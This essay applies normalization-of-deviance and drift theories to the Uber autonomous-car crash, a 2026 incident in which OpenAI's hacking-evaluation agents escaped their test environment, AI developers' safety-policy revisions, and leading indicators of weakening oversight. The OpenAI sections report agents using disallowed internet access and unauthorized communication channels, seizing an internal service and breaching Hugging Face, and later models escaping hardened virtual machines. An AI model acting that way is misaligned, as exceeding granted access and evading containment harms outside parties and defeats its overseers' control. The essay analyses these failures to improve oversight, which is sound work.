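The first and most surprising gap was in the software's design. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB as writing that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software identified Herzberg as a bicycle moving into the car's path. By then the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed the software to leave the response to the operator in that situation instead of braking hard.

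Braking would still have helped. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car as hard as a dry road usually allows, the car would have hit Herzberg at 25 mph, by a rough estimate. Pedestrians survive collisions at that speed much more often than at 39 mph.

### Which of Uber's steps were incremental?

Only one of these weaknesses clearly came from changing an established practice. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A second operator might have watched the road, or at least objected to the first one's phone use.

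Uber's change from two operators to one was a single large step rather than a gradual trend. It would look more like drift if Uber had first let the second operator do paperwork, then left the seat empty on quiet routes, and only later removed the position. If months without a serious crash persuaded managers that one operator was enough, they made the mistake that Feynman criticized at NASA, though an organization can make that mistake once without drifting.

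The drift theory is more useful for explaining how these decisions combined. Suppose each operator independently misses one hazard in 20, and automatic braking prevents three-fifths of the crashes that missed hazards would otherwise cause. With two operators and the braking, one hazard in 1,000 leads to a crash (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4). Switching off the braking raises this to 2.5 in 1,000, removing one operator instead raises it to 20 in 1,000, and doing both raises it to 50 in 1,000.

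The numbers are invented, and two bored people in one car would probably miss some of the same hazards. Uber's cars may never have had all these defenses at once. Still, relying on the operator instead of the brakes was riskier after the cut than before it. Uber had no safety plan or separate safety division, so it is hard to see whose job it was to notice this.

Normalization of deviance does not explain the crash well. The software was still under development, so misclassifying a pedestrian was the kind of mistake Uber's engineers expected, not a deviation. The NTSB criticized the company for failing to manage a risk it had anticipated. NASA's engineers at least had a procedure for examining erosion and recording why they accepted it, whereas Uber lacked adequate procedures for assessing risk.

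Some evidence points to structural secrecy. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, so Uber could have learned how its operators behaved. But the NTSB's criticism of Uber's oversight suggests that supervisors were not checking, not that they reported a problem and managers failed to understand it.

Complacency fits the Uber crash best. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency." That may be generous to her, since Tempe police determined that she was watching an episode of *The Voice*, according to Arizona Republic reporting cited by WNYC. People in the flight simulator experiments grew complacent only when they had other tasks, and Uber's operator chose hers herself. The NTSB's argument holds even if she was partly to blame, because a company that asks people to watch a car drive itself for hours should expect some of them to stop watching,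 and Uber had no effective plan for that.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking functions available while Uber's own software was driving, which shows that the two systems could work together. Uber also told the NTSB that its new software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This offers limited reassurance, because Uber's engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

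### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

The 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran the tests in an isolated environment, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to reach outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give enough dates to follow what the organization did.

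| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent taking part in unauthorized communication, and cases of disallowed internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to one of the evaluations; they advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and finds that agents have taken control of an internal service |
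| July 7 | Evaluations resume after repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert flags suspicious activity inside OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the evaluations |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and discloses this publicly |

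The first sign came more than six weeks before the breach, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and in a blog post the same day that they "should have." In the blog post, it also named weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs as a contributing cause.

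"Should have" is a stronger admission, but both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight." Judging the people on call in June would require knowing how many similar alerts they had dealt with that month and how many turned out to be harmless. If they had seen fifty, all harmless, letting the run continue was an ordinary decision that went badly.

### Was the June 27 decision normalization?

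OpenAI's 2026 incident is easy to read as normalization of deviance because it follows much of Vaughan's five-step sequence. OpenAI had set a limit on what agents could do, and some agents had exceeded it. On June 27, staff received an alert, investigated, traced the activity to a particular evaluation and advised that it could continue.

The decision may also have seemed reasonable because the evaluation was a hacking test, so staff could easily have explained an alert about apparent hacking. Similarly, NASA's engineers expected every launch to damage some tiles, which gave them a reason not to worry about foam. If the staff reasoned this way, they were treating a sign that the test had gone beyond its limits as a normal product of the test.

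But nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at July 7 to 13. Their review therefore left out late May and June 27, the dates that matter most here. The Challenger Commission, by contrast, could ask Mulloy and Lund to explain their reasoning.

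The response on July 5 counts against normalization. Responders took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and reported one to the outside company that made the software. If staff had come to accept this kind of behavior, they would probably have treated the new signs as more of the same. Unlike NASA, which kept flying with the same O-ring joint, OpenAI changed its system before it resumed.

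The restart on July 7 is harder to judge. It came only two days after OpenAI opened the incident, and the agents regained internet access by July 8. The short gap may reflect pressure to resume the evaluations, or just confidence in the repairs. The decision to restart resembles Mulloy's reasoning in 1985, when he trusted a better leak test to deal with the worst erosion. In both cases, people explained one failure well enough to continue without asking what else could fail in the same way.

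Eight weeks is also much shorter than the O-ring record, which covers more than four years in which NASA repeated its reviews before every flight. OpenAI is known to have decided to continue only twice, on June 27 and July 7, and the second decision followed repairs. Nobody has shown that the first served as a precedent for the second.

Calendar time may be the wrong measure, though, because AI agents can produce as many events in a week as a shuttle program does in years. The O-ring record up to 1982 doesn't look much like normalization either, because the repeated, documented acceptance came later. OpenAI's incident might have been the start of a similar process that the breach cut short. That is hard to rule out, but it shouldn't count as evidence, because almost any ignored warning could be the start of such a process.

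### Who knew, and who could have stopped the run

Structural secrecy has the strongest support of the three concepts. A team saw disallowed activity in late May. The staff who investigated on June 27 also learned that agents were communicating through an unauthorized channel. Yet according to OpenAI, the existence of that channel and the significance of the communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response on July 5.

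Those leaders were dealing with an outage and a compromised service, and they sensibly fixed the security weaknesses they knew about. If they had known that agents had been finding ways around their restrictions since May, they might have worried less about the particular weakness and more about what the agents would try next. They would then have needed a better reason to restart than that the service had been repaired.

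This resembles the Columbia case, but there McCormack gave Ham a weakened version of the engineers' doubts, while at OpenAI the information had apparently not reached the leaders. OpenAI's account does not show where the report from May stopped. The team may have told its own manager, filed the report where the security staff never looked, or decided it was a research problem.

This explanation calls for caution mainly because it comes from OpenAI itself, and a company looks better if its leaders did not know about a danger than if they knew and carried on. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier in the week it published the report, so the company had good reason to word it carefully. The account could still be true, and the admission about escalation is embarrassing too. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a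 run.

Missed signals and accepted signals also call for different remedies. A rule that sends such reports to leaders could have changed the decision if they did not know about the risk, but not if they knew and had judged it acceptable.

### A margin that shrinks while practice stays the same

OpenAI tightened its controls in July, and there is little sign that it loosened them step by step during those eight weeks. But the models became better at getting around them. OpenAI had based the controls on its understanding of the threat at the time, and it says the agents' capabilities showed that some of the controls were too weak.

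Feynman's bridge loses its safety factor if its beams crack or if the traffic gets heavier. Suppose a test environment is three times as strong as it needs to be, and the models' ability to break out doubles every four months. The margin will be gone in about 6.3 months (4 × log₂ 3), even if nobody relaxes any rules.

An investigator could still call this drift if each reuse of the environment for a slightly stronger model seemed a small, reasonable step. Supporting that reading would require knowing which models had run there before and how well anyone had tested the environment against each. The step to the main model in this incident may not have been small, since OpenAI describes that model as highly capable and built for internal research.

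OpenAI describes something like Dekker's idea of drift in its technical report. It warns that security gaps often result from human error or from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks." However, this is a general warning about computer systems, not a finding about what went wrong in July.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's reading

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue for a simpler explanation, that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions. They say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They seek a middle position between AI safety researchers, who mostly see such incidents as a failure to give models the right aims, and security specialists, who mostly see companies neglecting basic precautions. On this incident they largely agree with the security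 specialists, but they add that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

OpenAI says in its defense that it had tested the environment and that the agents used weaknesses nobody knew about. But it was already running software that monitors models' written reasoning on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, and it did not use that software on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because the company improved it using what it learned from this incident. The omission still supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view better than it supports drift, because OpenAI had not extended the monitoring to these tests in the first place, so there was no gradual withdrawal.

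Their broader claim is that AI companies have a "move fast and break things" attitude, which would be a form of production pressure. This may well be true, but it is hard to establish from a timeline that does not include the reasons for each decision. Vaughan began with a similar suspicion about NASA and gave it up after studying the supposed violations. Her experience is a reason to wait for OpenAI's internal records, which might still support the claim.

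Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. Uber's crash also happened during testing, and both companies had accepted weaker protection partly because their technology was unfinished. But Uber was testing on a public road, and OpenAI's agents could reach other companies' systems from their test environment once their isolation failed.

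If this reading is right, the remedy differs from the one for drift. An airline that has lengthened its greasing interval can go back to the old one, but Uber had no earlier safety plan to restore, and OpenAI's monitoring had never covered these evaluations. Kapoor and Narayanan propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which would also give investigators a baseline for measuring drift that both cases lack.

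## Are AI developers drifting or learning?

AI developers' written safety policies are closer to a baseline. They set out what a company will do before it trains or releases a more dangerous model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. The companies have since revised these policies, so outsiders can compare a company's promises from one year to the next.

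Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, propose using these revisions to investigate a larger claim. They argue that four mechanisms preceded past technological disasters and are all present in AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They conclude that these companies are predisposed to drift toward failure, even if they complete every safety procedure and nobody acts in bad faith.

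### The four mechanisms and the Boeing 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues draw the mechanisms from three cases. Challenger illustrates production pressure and false assurance. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates structural secrecy, because operators had long handled small faults informally, without reporting them. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, illustrates weakened oversight.

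After its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when it pitched up steeply. Boeing first intended MCAS to act rarely, but during development it gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes, MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly forcing the nose down.

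The FAA was supposed to catch such weaknesses. But Boeing employees acting as the agency's representatives did much of the safety analysis, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. According to Barkett and colleagues, trust built over decades had replaced independent checking.

The stepwise expansion of MCAS fits drift well. The oversight failure is harder to use as a warning sign. Boeing and the FAA had close ties for decades, mostly while Boeing was making safe aircraft, and the same account describes their cooperation as generally successful.

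Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Suppose that 2% of organizations with hazardous technology have a disaster in a given decade, and that all of those organizations have the four mechanisms. If 70% of the other organizations also have them, finding all four in a company raises its probability of disaster from 2% to only 2.8%. If 10% of the others have them, the probability rises to 17%.

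Nobody has measured that share, but the paper's evidence suggests it is high. Barkett and colleagues cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as showing these dynamics in every industry it examined. This makes it more likely that AI companies have them, but it also weakens the prediction. Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI companies are worse off because the mechanisms appeared one at a time in the historical cases but appear together in AI. Yet they write elsewhere that all four mechanisms contributed to the pattern behind the three disasters.

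### Do AI companies have all four?

Production pressure is easy to establish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real", although he thinks companies also compete to be more responsible.

The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Barkett and colleagues argue that developers treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, but they cite no company decision made on those grounds. At least one decision is evidence against their claim. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

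The paper cites safety researchers who resigned and said that their companies put products first as an example of structural secrecy. Their resignations are better evidence of a conflict over priorities, because a researcher who argues with senior managers, loses and resigns has at least been heard. The OpenAI leaders who had not heard about the earlier warnings in July 2026 are a closer example of structural secrecy.

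"Erosion" is also an odd word for oversight that Barkett and colleagues themselves call embryonic, and formal oversight has grown since 2023. Anthropic's announcement of a new safety policy (2026) lists laws in California and New York and a European code of practice that require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Outside oversight may still be weakening, as Barkett and colleagues argue, if companies' models advance faster than outsiders can learn to assess them.

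The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that AI companies work under conditions in which drift would be unsurprising. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and list further limits. Engineers can measure erosion in an O-ring, but they often can't tell whether a model's odd behavior is a warning. AI developers also discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The paper treats companies and governments together, although their incentives differ.

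### A test based on policy revisions

To distinguish learning from normalization, Barkett and colleagues suggest dating each policy revision and checking what happened before it. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become better qualified or stronger. If it is normalizing deviance, the revisions should follow competitive events, and the policy should become more permissive and make more allowance for what rivals do.

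This test partly measures production pressure rather than normalization. A company that relaxes a rule because a rival has moved ahead is giving in to that pressure, and it may fully understand the danger. Anyone testing for normalization should also look for Vaughan's sequence, in which people examine a departure from their own standard and then adopt it as the new standard.

Anthropic has the most detailed public record. The main changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the earlier versions listed in its changelog include:

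| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months, not three | Looser | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough testing |
| 2.0 | No fixed sixfold buffer before a danger threshold | Looser | Evaluation methods too immature to set one |
| 2.0 | Ability to replicate autonomously triggers more testing, not stricter safeguards | Looser | The ability, at that level, did not require them |
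| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter | Progress could outpace risk assessment |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Unnecessary complexity |
| 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | Tighter | Clearer triggers for stronger safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Looser | The threats in question did not warrant it |
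| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Looser | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| 3.0 | Risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review | Tighter | An earlier report had proved useful |

In April 2026, version 3.2 also let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

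The October 2024 revision comes closest to Vaughan's sequence. Anthropic had reviewed its compliance and found that one round of evaluations was three days late. In one domain, its tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, a safety factor much like the one on Feynman's bridge. Anthropic concluded that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, doubled the interval between evaluations and dropped the fixed buffer.

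The changes may still be justified. Rushed tests can miss more than late ones, and a buffer nobody can measure gives little protection. Anthropic also published the shortfalls and added new reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. But it dropped the buffer because nobody knew how to measure the margin, and that uncertainty is usually a reason to want a larger margin.

### Dropping the promise to pause

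Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for more capable models, according to wording reprinted in *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in such policies. Version 3.0 replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, when production pressure is likely to be strongest.

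Anthropic's reasons satisfy both sides of the test. It said it had learned that capability thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a lengthy laboratory trial did not settle how dangerous they were. It also said that one company might be unable to reach its higher safety levels alone. However, in a statement quoted by Firstpost, it attributed dropping the pause commitment to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy says that a situation in which a responsible developer falls behind careless ones "has not yet arisen", so the company changed its rule in anticipation of one.

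*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that METR's policy director worried that giving up clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In its defense, the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. It also announced this change openly. *Silent Revision* found that the same rewrite, less openly, removed a commitment to delete model weights. Anthropic had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a class but had not named that one.

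Developers seem to have made some revisions because a rule was about to become burdensome, a trigger that the test leaves out. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put the standard into effect. It rewrote the whole policy in 2026, before its models reached the higher levels. This timing is compatible with learning, because a company learns most about a rule when it has to apply it, but that is also when it is most tempted to relax the rule.

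### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is a clear example of the competitive clause that Barkett and colleagues associate with normalization. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

OpenAI's next rewrite of its safety rules followed new safety information. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI's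 *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and that it needed stronger safeguards. This looks like learning, although OpenAI was again rewriting a rule just as the rule began to affect one of its products.

Staffing changes could matter more than the wording, but the facts are disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team still exists.

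Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracked revisions by Google DeepMind and xAI and found that some changes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. In its detailed example, xAI introduced more discretionary language between February and August 2025. The study concludes that outsiders have difficulty telling adaptation from weakening when developers don't publish their reasons. The learning-or-normalization test is therefore of limited use for such revisions.

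### The pauses of autumn 2026

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of whether it is learning than the wording of its policy. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in late September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that fell short in alignment tests.

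OpenAI took longer to restart than it had in July, and before restarting it used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That puts the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

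OpenAI's training pause may have a less flattering explanation. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training costs less when paying customers can use the chips. The shelved model is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had already paid to train it.

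Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that the company was also moving many researchers to safety work.

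The delay counts against the view that version 3.0 was the start of a drift. Nine months after dropping its unconditional promise to pause, Anthropic paused despite competitive pressure and without a breach to respond to. But it did so at its own discretion, and a company under more financial strain might choose differently. Amodei's essay proposes laws to remove some of that discretion, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the pace of frontier development. Such laws would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which gives the company a commercial reason to want them.

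### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang managed programs on the safety team. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI gave no public details of the violations.

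The researchers dispute this. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in a joint letter they also deny leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of Astra.

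Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a disclosure rule while doing useful safety work. Even if every violation was real, colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong may become reluctant to discuss problems with outsiders, which would worsen structural secrecy. Only evidence from current employees could show whether that has happened. The letter expressed a more specific fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. So far OpenAI has not ended that work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR as one of four outside groups that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

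### How much the public record can settle

The record shows that Anthropic and OpenAI have made some promises conditional on their rivals' behavior, that Anthropic now publishes more about its risks, and that both companies have recently accepted delays for safety. It cannot show whether drift or learning will prevail. Anthropic has revised its policy seven times since 2023. If each revision were equally likely to follow safety news or a competitive event, at least six of the seven would follow competitive events by chance about 6% of the time, so even that lopsided a record would be weak evidence of drift.

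Competitive events are also so common that many revisions will come soon after one by chance. If rivals release major models at random, once every six weeks on average, about half of all dates fall within 30 days after a release. A powerful new model from a rival often also provides information about safety, so researchers who date the events would disagree about how to classify it.

The companies also write the reasons themselves, for readers who include customers and regulators. Drafts of the policies and employees' objections to them might strengthen the case for either drift or learning, much as NASA's internal documents changed Vaughan's conclusions.

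An organization can also become more cautious after an incident and still drift over a longer period. NASA made reforms after Challenger, but its managers still came to accept falling foam. OpenAI's new controls have existed for only a few months, while memories of the breach are fresh. A harder test will come after a year without incidents, when someone proposes cutting the monitoring because it still takes a fifth more computing power.

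## Measuring a shrinking margin before an accident

A manager deciding whether to cut that monitoring needs to know how much safety margin it provides. A year without incidents is weak evidence of a safe margin, for the same reason that 24 safe shuttle flights were. Incident counts are lagging indicators, which measure harm after it has happened. A leading indicator shows, before an accident, that the safety margin is shrinking. On Alaska Airlines' MD-80s, the flight hours between greasings could have been one.

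### What makes an indicator valid

A leading indicator has to track the margin and change early enough for somebody to act. It should also be hard to improve without making the system safer.

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes an alarm that did not meet this last condition. The chemical plant at Bhopal, India, stored a toxic liquid that had to stay cold. When the plant turned off its refrigeration unit, probably to save money, somebody also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so the liquid could warm without setting it off. In 1984 the chemical escaped and killed thousands of people.

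Collecting more measurements does not solve the problem. NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month on the shuttle program just before it lost Columbia, and according to Leveson none of them helped predict the accident.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind an approval

Any argument that a system is safe depends on assumptions about the equipment, the people who use it and their surroundings. Leveson proposes that engineers write these assumptions down and monitor them. In this approach, an indicator is a sign that a particular assumption has failed or is becoming dangerously weak.

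One of Leveson's examples is TCAS, which warns airline pilots of a possible collision. Its designers assumed that air traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for 20 years. Every TCAS unit can still pass inspection if traffic exceeds that density, so someone also has to measure the traffic.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than how probable failure is, because estimates of probability are often badly wrong. Boeing assumed that the 787's lithium-ion batteries would fail once in 10 million flight hours, but they failed twice in the first 52,000.

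Suppose a hospital approves an AI tool that drafts reports on scans, on the assumption that a specialist reads every output. The hospital could meet this assumption on paper with specialists who open each draft for four seconds. It therefore needs to spell out what "reads" involves. Leveson's method requires a check, a time and a planned action for each assumption:

| Assumption | Check | When | Action if it fails |
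|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist opens every scan and draft | Compare viewing logs with reports sent | Daily | Hold the unread reports |
| The specialist has time to read them | Compare workload with the level at approval | Weekly | Send fewer cases or add staff |
| The specialist notices wrong drafts | Plant known errors | Quarterly | Return to reading without drafts |
| Corrections reach the patient's record | Trace a sample of corrections | Quarterly | Repair the process and recheck past cases |
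| The model is the one the hospital approved | Run a fixed set of test cases | Weekly and at each update | Repeat the approval tests |

The hospital should choose the actions in advance because people tend to explain away bad news once it arrives.

The method seems practical. At a drinking water plant, a version of it produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and the staff adopted 14. But nobody has shown that those signs predict accidents. The method also depends on people noticing their own assumptions. Uber's engineers could not have monitored an assumption about where pedestrians cross the road if they did not realize they had made one.

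### Signs that reviewers are checking less

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for "signatures" of weakening oversight in reviewers' behavior. The simplest is review time. They consider it a warning if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviewers spend no longer on complex work than on simple work.

Review time can mislead because experienced reviewers read faster and because the recorded time includes interruptions such as phone calls. Comparing long and short outputs from the same month reduces some of this distortion. If a 500-line code change used to take four times as long to review as a 50-line one and now takes the same time, faster reading probably doesn't explain the change.

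The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a falling rate may mean reviewers are deferring more to the AI, but, as with the approval rates on GitHub, it may also mean that the AI has improved. Rechecking a sample of approved outputs can show which has happened. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends also examining the quality of overrides and whether reviewers were able to change the outcome.

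Mitchell and colleagues add a measure of their own, which tracks requests for evidence, such as how often a reviewer opens a source document when the stakes rise. They argue that a reviewer who stops asking questions "has likely stopped reviewing". This is plausible but untested. Requests will also fall if the AI starts attaching its sources, and a reviewer can open a document without reading it.

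None of these signatures would reveal whether reviewers could still do the work without the tool. A simulation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows why good everyday results can hide the loss of that ability. In the model, an organization with an excellent automated checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because practicing no longer seemed worthwhile. An organization with a weaker checker finds 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first fails.

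Gan and Gan recommend testing people on new cases with the tool switched off, and counting false alarms as well as misses, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. They use a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good outputs rejected)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs scores 2.5. A reviewer who catches 90% but wrongly rejects 25% scores 2.0, and so is worse at telling good outputs from bad ones.

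Such tests can overstate how well people perform, because people concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. The test cases may also be too familiar. If the checker fails because the work has changed, reviewers will face cases that are new to both them and the checker.

### Exceptions, postponed fixes and slow responses

Other indicators measure how the organization handles problems it already knows about. A high number of exceptions, such as permissions to skip a required review, can mean that a rule no longer governs the work. Leveson includes routine waivers among the risks in NASA's later safety organization. But exceptions also become rarer when somebody relaxes the rule. Alaska Airlines, for example, needed no exception to grease its jackscrews every 2,550 hours because its maintenance schedule had been relaxed to allow that interval.

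People may also stop asking for permission. Leveson warns that engineers will start to work around an approval process that takes too long, and suggests monitoring approval times. Managers should worry if exceptions fall while approvals get slower, because people may be bypassing the process.

A growing list of postponed fixes is another warning. Two years before the Bhopal accident, an audit reported most of the practices that led directly to it, but Union Carbide, the plant's owner, did not make sure anyone corrected them. How long serious faults have stayed open is a more useful measure than their number, because a team can shorten the list by fixing easy ones. Both figures improve if somebody closes a fault without repairing it, as happened with the O-ring erosion five days before Challenger's launch. An auditor can check for this by inspecting a sample of closed faults.

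When AI agents work quickly, the time from alert to decision matters a great deal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the response time into the time until a monitor flags the behavior, the time until a person looks, and the time until somebody fixes the problem. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Faster alerts would have saved little time, since nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began.

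Response times cover only what the monitor flags, and they improve when reviewers dismiss alerts without thought. They can also look excellent until a large incident. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, after automated filtering. Pistillo and colleagues point out that at that rate, 5,000 flags from one incident would take years to review, although the company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

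### Planting errors

Most of these indicators measure what reviewers do rather than whether they catch mistakes. An organization can directly measure how well they catch mistakes by planting known errors, also called seeded errors or canaries, among the outputs the reviewers check. This also avoids corrupted labels, because the tester knows the right answer without relying on the reviewers.

Airports have long done this with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report it, the system shows that the item was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without it.

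In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.9, better suited to decisions about someone's job, required 357 to 728 images per half-year.

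The researchers compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

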